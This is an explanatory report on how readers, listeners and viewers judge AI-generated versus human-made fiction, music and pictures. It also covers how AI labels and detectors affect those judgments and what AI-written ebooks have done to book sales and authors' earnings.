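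An odds ratio below 1 favors the human-written version. When trained writers judged the quality of versions the AI wrote from instructions alone, the odds ratio was 0.13, which means the AI won about 27% of the time. When general readers judged the style of the fine-tuned versions, it was 16.65, which means the AI won 80% of the time. These ratios are not wins per loss, since 16.65 wins per loss would mean the AI won 94% of the time.

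### Experts and general readers

The general readers disagreed a lot with one another, which their averages don't show. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, a score that is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On writing quality, the general readers' kappa was 0.08 for the versions written from instructions and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones. At 0.1, two readers agree on about 55 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The trained writers' kappa was 0.41 and 0.67.

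Low agreement can mean that tastes differ or that people chose carelessly. To limit carelessness, the researchers required written reasons and dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, so differing tastes probably explain much of the disagreement. If so, general readers tended to prefer the machine's writing but disagreed about which passages were good. A human writer preferred by only 30% of such readers still appeals to many people, and a novelist can earn a living from a small share of the reading public.

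Experts and general readers also gave different reasons for their preferences. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the purpose of the imagery. When GPT-4o was prompted to imitate the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, it compared a stretch of empty weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two of the three experts criticized the simile. They also disliked an ending that explained what the passage had just shown. One of them praised the fine-tuned version for its idiosyncratic voice. In interviews after the study, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

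Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the versions written from instructions but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one passage out of 30). Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less often the trained writers chose it, and clichés explained about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. General readers were no less likely to choose machine-like passages, even before fine-tuning.

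### Why the studies disagree

In other blind tests, readers' preferences have ranged from favoring AI writing to almost always favoring human writing. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, gathered five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, to find out why. Business students preferred film synopses by a small language model to ones by average writers 58% of the time. Literature students preferred AI stories 23% of the time. Critics preferred GPT-4's writing to the novelist Patricio Pron's 13% of the time. Critics and professional writers preferred early chatbots' stories to ones from *The New Yorker* 2% of the time.

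The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that person would prefer, and recorded which features the model relied on. They then sorted the readers by computer into two groups, using those features alone. One group was mostly lay readers, who liked elaborate sentences and a rich vocabulary as long as the text stayed easy to read. The other was mostly experts, who cared more about the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and shifts in emotion. The human stories that experts liked were less cheerful than the AI ones, and their sentences connected less smoothly.

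Two other results suggest that the difference between judges explains at least part of the fall from 58% to 2%, even though the lay readers compared machines with average writers and the experts compared them with some of the best. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, both groups judged the same pairs, and GPT-4o scored 19% among experts and 62% among general readers. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery had ordinary readers compare AI poems with those of canonical poets, including Shakespeare, and the readers rated the AI poems higher.

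The results depend on who is judging, and the right judges depend on what one wants to predict. The experts resemble a literary prize jury, while the general readers resemble the customers of an online bookstore. The general readers slightly favored the machine's writing on quality even before any fine-tuning.

### What an imitation test leaves out

In the fifty-author test, the writers and the models both worked from a summary of a scene by the original author, so neither had to invent a character, a situation or a reason for the reader to care. The test measures prose style, which matters in literary fiction, but a romance or crime reader may choose a book for its plot.

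Readers judging quality compared the AI's imitations of famous authors with imitations by graduate students. They never chose between the AI's version of Ishiguro and Ishiguro's own writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues nevertheless cite readers' preference for AI imitations of distinctive voices to dispute Judge Chhabria's view that famous authors have little to fear from dilution. The result is bad news for anyone who hopes to earn money as a ghostwriter, but it is weaker evidence about an author such as Agatha Christie, whose readers want books by her.

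The evidence is narrower than the number of judgments suggests. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, so all the results for fine-tuning depend on 30 machine passages. The machine's share of votes for quality ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed, but one passage per author is too few to tell whether the model is better at imitating Strayed or happened to produce one good passage. The researchers also occasionally replaced a passage that left out part of the summary or copied the original, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies. This help doesn't necessarily overstate what the machine can do, because a publisher could go further by generating 20 versions and keeping the best.

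The same experiment produced the $81 median cost of imitating an author. Fine-tuning cost $25 per million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), and generating 100,000 words cost another $3. The total ranged from $25 to $276 per author, but a second manuscript in the same voice would cost only the $3 for generation. Authors with few books were cheap to imitate, and the amount of training text made no detectable difference to how often readers preferred the imitation.

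### Longer texts and newer models

The researchers defend testing short passages by arguing that any longer work has to sustain the same voice and quality, and that people also write novels piece by piece. But small faults add up over a book. If each page of a human novel had a 0.1% chance of making a reader give up, and each page of a generated one had a 1% chance, a one-page test would almost never reveal the difference. Over 300 pages, though, 74% of readers would finish the human novel and 5% would finish the generated one. These rates are invented, but the blind tests described here couldn't rule them out, because none recorded whether people finished a book, reread it or bought the author's next one.

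Longer comparisons have so far gone better for people. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen fiction readers compared professional and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts, about 25 to 30 pages. They preferred the human version overall, but they often found the AI version readable, sometimes preferred it, and couldn't reliably tell which version was AI. Length may explain why AI lost here but won in the fifty-author test. Another possible reason is that the professional translators were doing their usual work, while the graduate students in the fifty-author test were writing in somebody else's voice.

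A small test of scripts for short dramas had a similar result. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 a library of writing guidance drawn from twenty novels, and five readers compared the model's scripts for 15 episodes with human ones. They preferred the human script 47 times and the model's 21 times, with seven ties, and complained most often about the model's dialogue. Two of the five readers were co-authors of the paper and had no obvious reason to favor the human scripts.

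The best-known test of 2026 also used short passages. In March, *The New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson with five pairs of texts. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this result in support of their own. With that many readers, chance can't explain the lead, but five pairs are a tiny sample of writing. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI model Claude chose the human passages as well as writing its own version of each, and describes some of the human passages as not especially good. FlowingData (2026) objected that isolated passages don't have to stay coherent over a longer text, and guessed that longer passages would favor human writers, for now.

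GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all have successors, so the fifty-author results may understate what AI can do now. But readers seem to notice only limited improvement. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by older models with stories by *reasoning models*, which work through a task before answering. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o 60% to 63% of the time, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 did. They chose the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 over its predecessor only 43% of the time, a result that could be due to chance. AI judges favored the reasoning models in 89% of comparisons, apparently in part because of shorter sentences. Developers who rely on such judges could therefore overstate how much readers would notice the improvement in fiction.

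### Music

Music studies usually test whether people can identify the AI song, not whether they like it. The most widely quoted result is Deezer's finding that 97% of people failed such a test, which the company repeated in October 2026 when Wendel announced its filter for AI music. Ipsos played people three rock tracks and asked them whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Anyone who misjudged even one track counted as failing, as O'Brien noted in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*.

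Someone who guessed by coin toss would get all three tracks right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of the listeners did. This suggests that they shared a wrong idea of what AI music sounds like, for example that it can't sound polished. The 3% figure also doesn't show how many people got two tracks right. Since everyone heard the same three tracks, the result may depend as much on those songs as on AI music in general.

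Listeners are better at telling AI songs from human ones when the songs are similar. For *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to 308 people. One song in each pair was made by an ordinary user of the AI music service Suno and the other by an independent artist. When the pairs were random, people who named one song as the AI's were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were in the same genre and sounded alike, people were right 66% of the time. Those who had played an instrument for years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services.

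Those percentages cover only cases where listeners picked one song as AI-generated. In the other 43% of answers, listeners said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Counting those answers as wrong would cut the overall success rate from 60% to about 34%. Deezer's scoring was similarly strict, so its 97% is not directly comparable to the 53% and 66%.

The evidence on what people like is thinner and slightly favors AI. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Grötschla and colleagues generated songs from descriptions of existing ones by independent artists, and listeners generally preferred the AI songs. The AI songs had an advantage because the researchers curated them by hand and the human songs were by little-known musicians.

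In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners preferred the AI music in 51% of choices and the human music in 43%, but they more often judged the human music the more effective at being calm or upbeat, by 59% to 34%. The test wasn't fully blind, because some listeners saw labels, and some labels were false. Of the 34 people who preferred the AI's calm track, 32 believed a person had composed it. People may have liked the AI music partly because they thought it was human-made.

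### Pictures

Blind tests of computer-made pictures go back to the 1960s, when Michael Noll used a computer to imitate *Composition with Lines* (1917) by the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian. According to Figueiredo and colleagues, people often couldn't tell which picture was which, and recent studies of AI image generators have reached similar conclusions. Mondrian's picture consists of short horizontal and vertical strokes, so a program that places such strokes by rule can come close to it. The difficult part was to think of painting that way in 1917, and viewers can't credit Mondrian for that when they compare the two pictures side by side. Most buyers of illustrations only want a picture in an existing style, so they have no reason to consider who thought of the style first.

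## What changes when people know a machine made it

Blind tests hide whether a person or a machine made a work, but audiences often learn or guess this. The *label effect* is the change in how people rate, choose or pay for a work when they are told that a machine made it. To measure it, researchers show people the same work under different labels, so that differences in quality can't explain the result.

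### The same work under two labels

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that the author line made hardly any difference to how readers rated very short fiction. They had the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two cheerful stories of about 200 words and recruited 300 Americans to read one each. Some readers saw a line crediting J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer," some saw one crediting Claude, and the rest saw no author line. The researchers excluded people who misremembered the author or failed a question about the story, leaving 254. On a scale of 1 to 7 that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 under Taylor's name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author.

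The researchers expected the unlabeled stories to score between the other two, but they scored lowest, and all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With about 80 readers per name, the results are consistent with anything from an AI penalty of about two-thirds of a point to a bonus of about a quarter of a point. A large penalty is unlikely for stories like these, but there could be a modest one or none.

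In Abel and Johnson's experiment, by contrast, the AI label lowered readers' ratings of the story, but not the money or time they would give up to finish it. Rating a story costs nothing, so some people may give a low rating to express disapproval of AI in general. What they would pay is better evidence of how much they want to read on, though finishing one short story is a small commitment compared with buying a novel.

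Poetry readers also seem to care about the label. In one part of Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, 466 people rated ten poems, half of them AI-generated, after being told that each was written by a named poet or that each was written by an AI program. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the label changed ratings by about as much as readers' own guesses did when they weren't told the author. The comparison probably overstates the label's effect, because the human label included a known poet's name, which readers may have admired.

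The evidence of a penalty is more consistent for pictures. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the researchers presented them as AI-generated. Chen and colleagues review several similar experiments. In one, the label lowered ratings even though participants said they couldn't tell AI-made work from human-made work. In another, people rated an image without knowing its origin, then lowered their rating once they learned that AI had made it.

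Chen and colleagues also report that AI labels make music less appealing. In a related experiment by Shank and colleagues, two samples of nearly 150 listeners heard only human-composed excerpts and guessed whether a person or an AI had composed each one. They gave lower ratings to the excerpts they attributed to AI. The quality of AI music can't explain this difference, but some listeners may have guessed "AI" because they disliked what they heard.

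The setting may explain why the penalty varies so much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles, some labeled as AI. The label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Todasco and Cesare's readers each saw one story and had nothing to compare it with. Bookstores and streaming services offer a mixture, so their customers may react more strongly.

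### Why people mark the same work down

One explanation is effort. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes for an unnamed author and 6 minutes for Claude. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. They may have guessed longer because they enjoyed it. But the AI label barely changed average enjoyment, so either effort matters less than this link suggests or something else made up for the lower guesses. For one of the two stories, readers who saw Claude's name enjoyed it about a point more than their guesses would predict, perhaps because they were impressed that a machine could write it.

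Another explanation is that the label removes the sense that somebody meant something by the work. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a work less creative and awe-inspiring when it had an AI label, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. That fits the explanation, but people who hold that belief may also dislike AI for other reasons.

Moral objections are harder to separate from fear for artists' jobs. Todasco and Cesare asked a single question about how positive people felt toward AI, and the answers could reflect both. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but enthusiasts were not. The average penalty can therefore be near zero even when some readers mind a good deal. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust because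 people considered the work less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not they had already suspected AI use.

In an Ipsos survey for Deezer, published on November 17, 2026, 69% of 9,000 people in eight countries said fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods. While 54% would object if an artist they love left nearly all the work on a song to AI, 45% accepted using AI to produce, mix or master one. Many people seem to object less to artists using AI as a tool than to AI replacing them.

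The label effect might shrink as people get used to AI, but none of these experiments followed the same people for months or years. The Deezer survey offers indirect evidence because Ipsos also ran it in 2025. Over the year, the share of people who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 points to 84%, but the share of streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity fell by five points to 61%. In the United States, the share who called AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%, so wider use of AI has evidently not made Americans warmer toward AI music.

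Brazilians are the most likely to think they have heard fully AI-generated music (63%) and the most positive about it. Hearing it may have made them like it more, or people who already liked the idea may have sought it out.

### What listeners want and what they have

In the same survey, about 80% agreed that services should clearly label music that is fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, and 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. But when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October, nearly 57% had at least one such track.

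The two figures describe different people, and those who switch services may not be typical. Some may have chosen Deezer because it labels AI music. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% of them would be wrong about their own playlists (74 + 57 − 100).

Neither figure shows what people would choose if they knew what they were hearing. The 80% is a stated preference for labels, and many of the people who want them might still listen to AI music, since only 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated tracks.

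The 57% figure is closer to a revealed preference, but most of these listeners probably didn't know they had AI music. A small share of AI tracks could also produce a figure that high. If each track in a library had a 1% chance of being AI-generated, someone with 84 tracks would have a 57% chance of having at least one. The figure doesn't show whether people ever played the track. It also depends on how often Deezer's software mistakes human music for AI. If it mislabeled one in a thousand human-made tracks, 39% of people with 500 human-made tracks would appear to have some AI music.

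A better test would show labels to a random half of new subscribers and count how many of the labeled tracks they skipped or deleted, compared with the other half.

### When readers suspect a machine

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), a debut novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a migrant's journey from Haiti to Canada, was one of the most talked-about novels of 2026 in France. It won the Fnac prize on September 21. Hours later, Orélien faced accusations, started by an anonymous account on X, that he had generated much of the book with AI. The novel lost its place in a prize contest, but readers kept buying it at first.

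On September 25 the Goncourt Academy, which awards France's top literary prize, removed the novel from its longlist. It cited researchers and journalists who had concluded that AI "in all likelihood very largely" produced the book. But detection tools gave different results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later said in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that the detectors had all agreed.

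Allegations of plagiarism added to the controversy. The Montreal newspaper La Presse reported that a column Orélien published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article in The Philippine Star. He has since admitted plagiarism in old columns and, as Dancey-Downs notes, says he used AI for research. But he denies that a machine wrote any sentence of the novel, and he has called the campaign against him racially motivated.

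Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, stood by him until October 21, when it announced that technical experts had found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some of his working files (Chauvin, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, 2026). Orélien also couldn't produce drafts from before the autumn of 2025. Boréal concluded that he had used AI in the writing process, and it will neither reprint the novel nor publish his other books (La Télé, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026). The next day he still insisted that he had written the book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026). A tag shows that somebody ran a file through an AI tool, but not how much of the text the tool wrote, so the novel could be AI-assisted or fully AI-generated.

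The novel's sales in France rose from 12,506 printed copies to 18,254 in the week of the accusations, making it the country's best-selling novel, according to Noovo Info's *Les ventes du roman de Thélyson Orélien en hausse après la polémique* (2026). The increase doesn't show that readers were indifferent to AI, because sales were already climbing every week, the Fnac prize came in the same week, and readers could still believe Orélien's denial. The scandal may also have made people curious.

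The publisher Hachette canceled another novel, *Shy Girl*, over suspected AI use. Such cancellations are evidence of what publishers fear, but little evidence of how readers would react, since readers lose the chance to decide for themselves. Publishers also react differently from one another. Grasset, Orélien's French publisher, belongs to the same group as Hachette, yet in September it expressed "absolute trust" in him.

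Innocent writers can come under suspicion too. In 2026 critics accused Jamir Nazir, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI, partly because of some baffling sentences. According to Dancey-Downs, the Commonwealth Foundation investigated, was satisfied that he hadn't used AI, and named him the overall winner. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens offers her drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof that she wrote *Wild Horse Country*.

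Ordinary readers seldom raise the issue. Dibia collected 863 critical reviews, with one to three stars, of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026, and had an AI model score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Only 4.4% of the reviews reached the threshold for suspicion. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, where three titles attracted all the accusations, and less than 6% in each of the other seven categories. (None of the eight was fiction, so romance readers may behave differently.)

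Reviewers often seem to use "AI-generated" as an insult for bad writing. Reviews that suggested a book was AI-generated complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviews did. Two of them were about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Other accusations had better evidence, such as an author who appeared not to exist or pictures of the wrong plants in a gardening guide.

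Suspicion of AI authorship didn't appear to hurt a book's rank on the bestseller lists, where suspected books placed about as high as the others. The most heavily accused book, a self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT, averaged 4.1 stars, though half of its critical reviews in the sample called it AI-written. But Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so the data would not include a book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

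### What labels and detectors miss

A preference for human work can't protect human artists if people don't know which works a machine made. Chen and colleagues show this with an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI, and then named a favorite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. Among the people who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favorite, only slightly below the 52% expected if they had picked at random. Four-fifths of those who chose an AI-made picture believed that a human had made it. The test probably favored AI because the organizer removed pictures with obvious defects, but sellers can do the same.

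People also tended to think that a person had made whatever they liked. They judged their own favorite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made only 55% of the time. The pattern held for both AI-made and human-made favorites. Similarly, when readers rated a poem before guessing its author, each extra point on a seven-point scale made them about 11 percentage points more likely to think a person wrote it. Suspicion therefore falls mostly on work that people dislike, as it did in the Amazon reviews, and the generated novels that compete best with human ones are the least likely to be suspected.

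Disclosure could solve this, but few buyers benefit from it now. Dibia notes that Amazon doesn't show shoppers what authors disclose to it. Readers can also miss or forget visible labels. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of readers couldn't correctly name the author they had just seen, or recall that there was none.

Incomplete labeling could make things worse. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research in which putting warnings on only some items made people trust the unmarked ones more, even after the researchers explained how they had applied the warnings. If books work the same way, a store that labels AI novels only when their authors disclose AI use will make the undisclosed ones seem more human.

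Detection software could catch some of the rest, though in the fifty-author test Pangram's success rate fell from 97% for models given only instructions to 3% after fine-tuning. Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of them AI-generated, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human ones (an assumed rate). If the 50 resemble the instructed passages, the detector flags about 48 of them and 9 or 10 human manuscripts, so about one in six flagged manuscripts is human-written. If they resemble the fine-tuned passages, it flags one or two of them and still flags 9 or 10 human manuscripts, so most flagged manuscripts are human-written. A detector that analyzes only the prose would also miss a novel that a person wrote from a machine-generated plot.

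People are not reliable at spotting AI text. Dibia cites a study in which training raised their accuracy to only about 55%. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, at least with nonfiction. They treat flawless grammar as a sign of AI, whereas some of the Amazon reviewers cited bad grammar as one.

The larger the label effect is, the more a seller gains by hiding the machine. Consider again the reader who values a human author at $8, and so buys a $6 human novel over an equally enjoyable $1 generated one. Someone who conceals that a novel is AI-generated can charge her $6 instead of $1. But if she learns that some novels under human names are fakes, the name is worth less to her:

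*value of a human name = $8 × the chance that a person really wrote the book*

Once that chance falls below 62.5%, the name is worth less to her than the $5 difference, so she buys the cheaper novel. Honest novelists then lose her as a customer too, even though she wants human writing as much as before.

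## What has happened in the book market

Amazon sells both AI-generated and human-written ebooks without labeling them. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, studied new ebooks of every kind and concluded that readers had gained a little. Chakrabarty and colleagues, three of whom also ran the fifty-author blind test, tracked sales of self-published novels and concluded that human authors were earning less per book. Both conclusions can be right, because readers can benefit from a wider choice while each book earns less.

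### Three times as many ebooks

Amazon's search page gives a rough count of the ebooks released in any month and category. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel collected these counts for English-language ebooks in 30 categories from 2020 to 2025. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Monthly releases of travel books grew about ninefold between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025. Self-help grew fivefold and romance threefold, but literature and fiction grew by only 30%.

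The spread of chatbots over the same years doesn't by itself show that they wrote the extra books. To check, the two economists ran the detector Pangram on the 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen ebooks for the May 2026 revision of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They counted a book as containing AI text if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. The share of such books was near zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

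A simple sum gives a similar answer. If people still publish as many books without AI as in 2022, and AI accounts for all the growth, then

*AI share = (releases now − releases in 2022) ÷ releases now.*

Releases have risen from 100,000 to 300,000. If AI accounts for all of the increase, AI-written books make up two-thirds of current releases, which matches the detector's estimate. This suggests that the detector is about right, and that AI has so far added to the books people were already writing rather than replaced them.

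Most of the added books have few readers. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of ratings as a proxy for readership, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. Books containing AI got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had worse sales ranks, so the gap isn't only due to readers being less inclined to rate them. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel mention one author whose 456 titles had received 37 ratings in total.

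Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In eight smaller categories, the economists could follow authors from book to book. More than 40% of recent books by newcomers contained AI, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023, and authors who had been more successful were less likely to use it. In 2023, books containing AI got about 89% fewer ratings than the rest, but only about 35% fewer than books without AI by the same author. By 2025 the overall gap had narrowed to 78%. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement within authors' own work to better software, because practice with AI made no significant difference.

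### What readers gained

Economists measure a buyer's gain as *consumer surplus*, the difference between what something is worth to her and what she pays. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a standard model of how people choose among similar products. If all the books were equally appealing, the model would work out roughly as

*readers' gain ∝ (number of books)^(1 − σ),*

where σ measures how interchangeable readers find the books. At 0, each new book adds about as much as the last one, and at 1, new books add nothing. The economists used 0.443, taken from their earlier research. At that value, tripling the number of books would raise readers' gain by about 80%. Their actual estimate for 2025 was 7%, because the AI books were so much less appealing than the others. The estimate also depends on σ. It falls to 3% at 0.75 and rises to 10% at 0.25.

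The 7% figure dates from May. In January, before they had used a detector, the economists compared the books of 2020–2022 with those of 2023–2025 and put the gain at "a quarter to a half". *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the research organization that issues the paper, gives 5% to 10% for much the same comparison. In the May revision, the economists estimated only how much the books containing AI added to each year's new releases: 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. In the abstract of the latest revision, they describe the gain as modest and give no percentage. They also changed "quality" in the title to "usage", a more accurate word for what ratings count.

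Even 7% overstates what readers gained, because it compares new books only with other new books, and people can also read everything published earlier. The model also assumes that nobody spends time sorting through bad books, so an extra book can never leave a reader worse off. On the blog Conversable Economist, an economist who reads a lot of mysteries says some are middling and could probably be improved with AI. He expects a modest gain from more choice in the middle of the market, provided readers can easily ignore the worst books.

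### What self-published novels earn

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, uses a random sample of self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers got the full text of 14,419 of these novels from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter through Pangram, an AI-text detector. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures through June 2026.

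The table shows how the novels did in their *launch window*, which covers preorders and the first 90 days on sale.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of novels | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average novel with no AI text sold nearly twice as many copies as the average novel with more than 25% AI text. Novels with a moderate amount of AI text also sold much better than those with a large amount. Those with between 25% and 50% made up 5% of the sample and 4.2% of sales, while those with more than half made up 15% of the sample and only 7.9% of sales. That may be partly because stronger writers use less AI.

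Novels with more than 25% AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales in the sample by the second quarter of 2026, so the three-year average understates their recent share. The sample leaves out everything released before 2023 and almost everything from traditional publishers, so this is not 20% of all genre fiction sold on Amazon.

### Why one study finds so much more AI

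Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in more than half of 2025's new ebooks, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20% of the novels they studied. Part of the difference comes from how much AI text a book needed to be counted. Counting every novel with any flagged passage, as Reimers and Waldfogel did with ebook previews, raises the 20% to 37%.

The economists' figure is probably too low because they used previews. A preview can't show that a novel with a human-written opening has an AI-generated chapter near the end. Only 5% of their previews mixed human and AI text, but mixtures are common in whole novels. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that nearly 1,000 of the 14,419 novels were more than 90% AI-generated and over 4,000 others contained a smaller amount.

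The choice of books probably explains most of the remaining difference. The economists included nonfiction, and travel had the highest AI share, while romance and literary fiction were among the five lowest categories. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only fiction and left out titles that never rose above 1.5 millionth place in Amazon's sales ranking, which would exclude many of the AI books that nobody buys. Their 20% figure also covers the whole period since January 2023, including the months when hardly anyone was publishing AI novels.

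Detector errors could push either figure up or down. Pangram's developers say it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts. If that rate applied independently to each passage in a 250-passage novel, about one in ten entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage. Those novels would move from the "none" row of the table to the "up to 25%" row, but hardly any would reach 25%. But Pangram also missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages in the fifty-author test, so some of the novels in the "none" row may be AI-generated.

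### Nineteen times the books, nine times the money

In their most quoted result, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of novels selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by more than half. Some of that fall would have appeared even without AI, because the sample contains no novels from before 2023.

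Suppose that 100 novels come out every quarter, and that each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter of the sample, 100 novels are selling and they earn $100,000. By the thirteenth, which corresponds to early 2026, 1,300 novels are selling. The newest 100 earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $120,000. The number of selling novels has grown 13-fold and revenue 2.2-fold, so revenue per selling novel has dropped from $1,000 to $169. The market has not changed, and the drop occurs only because the sample now includes many older books that still sell a few copies.

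Releases also grew. The total number of novels released by early 2026 was 38.3 times the number released in the first quarter of 2023, but would have been only 13 times that number if releases had stayed steady. The figures 19.2 and 8.9 are not enough to determine how much of the fall in revenue per novel came from the extra releases and how much came from the sample's starting date.

The researchers' other comparison avoids this problem by using novels of the same age. They compared the launch-window revenue of novels released in 2023 and 2025, counting only those that sold at least one copy. Revenue per novel fell in six of eight genres. Poorly selling AI novels could have dragged down the average, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only novels with no AI text. Revenue per novel fell in seven of the eight genres and rose 35% in the other, which combines fantasy, supernatural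 fiction and horror.

### What sales records can't prove

The cohort comparison is good evidence that self-published human novels released in 2025 earned less at launch than those released in 2023. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the drop, because nobody knows what the 2025 novels would have earned if the AI novels had never appeared.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is unlikely to be the cause, because human novels did better in the fantasy group, which AI reached latest and least. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the evidence depends heavily on one group of genres, and fantasy could simply have become more popular. The timing also doesn't fit dilution neatly, because revenue per novel rose in 2024 for novels with and without AI text, when AI novels were already spreading. It fell below its 2023 level only after that.

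The researchers also report that novels with no AI text held 88% of the top 25 places in genres and months with the fewest AI novels, and 63% in those with the most. Some of that difference would appear even if rankings were random, because human novels make up a smaller share of the titles where AI novels are more common.

Reimers and Waldfogel's results help rule out another explanation, that people were publishing many more novels without AI and those novels took sales from one another. According to the latest revision of their paper, authors who were active before chatbots have released more books, while their output without AI has stayed stable. The economists describe this as evidence that AI hasn't displaced those authors, but it shows only that they are still publishing. Authors whose books each earn less may publish more of them to make up the difference.

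The sales figures also don't show why a human novel would lose a sale. Chakrabarty suggested to Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may no longer appear among Amazon's related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. That is plausible, but the researchers had no data on Amazon's recommendations or advertising.

### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited is where one would expect AI novels to harm human authors most, because authors are paid from a shared fund and subscribers pay $12 a month however many books they read. About half of the ebooks released since 2020 were in the program at the start of 2026, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. Its catalog has grown from 600,000 titles in 2014 to a reported five million or more.

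Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles to those with the fewest. In both groups, novels with no AI text had a larger share of sales than novels with more than 25% AI text, but in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles, their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue.

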